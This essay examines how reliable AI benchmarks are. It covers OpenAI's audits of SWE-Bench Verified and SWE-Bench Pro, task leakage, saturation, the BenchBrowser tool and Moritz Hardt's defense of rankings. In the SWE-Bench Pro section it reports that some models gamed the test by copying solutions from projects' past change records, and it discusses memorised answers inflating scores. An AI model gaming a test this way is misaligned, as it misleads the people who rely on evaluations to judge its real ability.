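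- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task didn't mention. In one case the programmers had fixed three problems at once. The task described one of them and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

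The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. With 500 tasks, the margin of error on that score is about 3.4 points, so the benchmark could hardly have distinguished the leading model from a perfect one.

OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or details of the description. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the exact change and its line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so it is unclear how much the leaks raised scores.

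The best clue that tasks had leaked is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved them only because of leaks, the leaks added 6.2 points to its score on these tasks alone. In its reasoning for one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state and associated it with a particular version of the software. A human programmer might know that too, so such knowledge doesn't always mean that the model memorized the answer. OpenAI is probably right that small gains near the top no longer meant much, but its audit doesn't cast doubt on the much larger gains that models had made before.

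### The replacement, and saturation

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers had identified 249 (34.1%).

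These figures imply that models were passing many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 65.9%, 14.4 points below the best score. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions through. Even if the leading model passed all of those tasks, it must have gained at least 5 more points from tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

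Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for about a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 40%, and four-fifths of the failures of a model that scores 80%. A benchmark can therefore saturate well below 100%, and the last few points may depend more on knowledge of the test than on ability.

Developers can replace a saturated benchmark, as Artificial Analysis regularly does in its index. In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's benchmarking team explains why it finds saturation less alarming than it seems and how AI can help build new tests faster. AI can also help check tests, as the SWE-Bench Pro audit demonstrates. But finding a new test's faults takes time, and SWE-Bench Pro was nearly saturated by the time its faults were known.

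Keeping the tasks secret makes leaks less likely, but it prevents outsiders from finding faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that nobody can check the internal benchmarks that AI companies now cite when they release a model. He proposes that every score come with an audit trail, including the results of human review, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so others can't calculate that second score. An audit trail for the tasks wouldn't prevent other problems, such as the selective publication of scores on Arena.

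### What a benchmark's label leaves out

A benchmark with faultless tasks can still be wrong for a particular use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps people check whether a benchmark suits their use. A user describes the use in ordinary language, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool finds the most similar items among tens of thousands from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, and a model judge removes the obviously irrelevant ones. The process takes about five seconds.

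A search for "programming in Python" turns up far more benchmark items than one for "programming in Go". A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability in Go. Coverage can also be narrow within a subject. BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task has questions about the hierarchy of deities but none about the origins of spiritual texts.

The choice of items can reverse a ranking. Some of the best models on the multiple-choice questions in Hindu Knowledge came close to last on related items from HellaSwag, where the model has to complete a passage. The two sets differed in format as well as content, so the result doesn't prove that the models' knowledge was patchy. But someone choosing a model for questions about Hinduism would reach opposite conclusions from two sets of items that both seem relevant.

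BenchBrowser works less well for specific uses. A model judge rated about 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for broad topics such as law, but only 56% for practical requests such as tips for winter gardening. A search for advice on combining ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets would probably have the same problem. Diddee and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contain few such items, in which case poor search results would indicate a gap in the benchmarks.

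### Hardt's defense of rankings

Benchmarks have been useful despite their many faults. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the criticism. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock their test data away, but they put it on the internet and competed on it for years. The field made enormous progress by doing so. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing images. In 2012, a neural network beat all its rivals on ImageNet and set off the boom in deep learning.

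Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks rank models reliably even when the scores mean little. Models' accuracy changes from one image dataset to another, but their order mostly stays the same. The ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matches the ranking on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

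This is strong evidence about designs but weaker evidence about finished language models, because the researchers trained each design again on the new data, which someone choosing a chatbot can't do. Hardt himself says that the old stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, and that a weaker language model may win because its training included more practice for the test.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems, but the rankings became much more consistent once all the models had practiced. This supports his explanation for at least some of the disagreement between benchmarks. But customers use models without this extra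 practice, so for them a difference in preparation may be a real difference in quality.

### Rankings or measurement standards?

The opposing case starts from the social sciences, where researchers have to explain why a test measures what its name suggests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, however large it is, because each is a limited collection of particular tasks. *Measuring what Matters* turns the same concern into a checklist.

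Much of the disagreement arises because people use scores for different purposes. A researcher comparing two training methods needs only a reliable ranking, but a hospital checking whether a model's advice is safe needs to know what the score means, because even the top-ranked model could be too dangerous to use. Hardt's evidence doesn't help the hospital, since he agrees that absolute scores don't carry over.

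The disagreement is about whether careful construction makes a benchmark's ranking of models better. Nobody knows how much faster the field might have progressed with better tests, so its history can't settle this, but an experiment could. Researchers would take many benchmarks for one ability, such as giving medical advice, and have independent reviewers rate each against the checklist. They would then give a few dozen models to real users and rank the models by how well those users did. If the carelessly built benchmarks predicted this ranking as well as the careful ones, Hardt's view would gain a lot of support. If the careful ones did clearly better, the extra work would be worth it even for people who only want to know which model to choose.

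The models would have to be close in overall strength. Otherwise almost any benchmark would rank them correctly because of the general differences that factor models detect. Bean and colleagues' medical trial is the closest to such an experiment so far, but it compared only three models.
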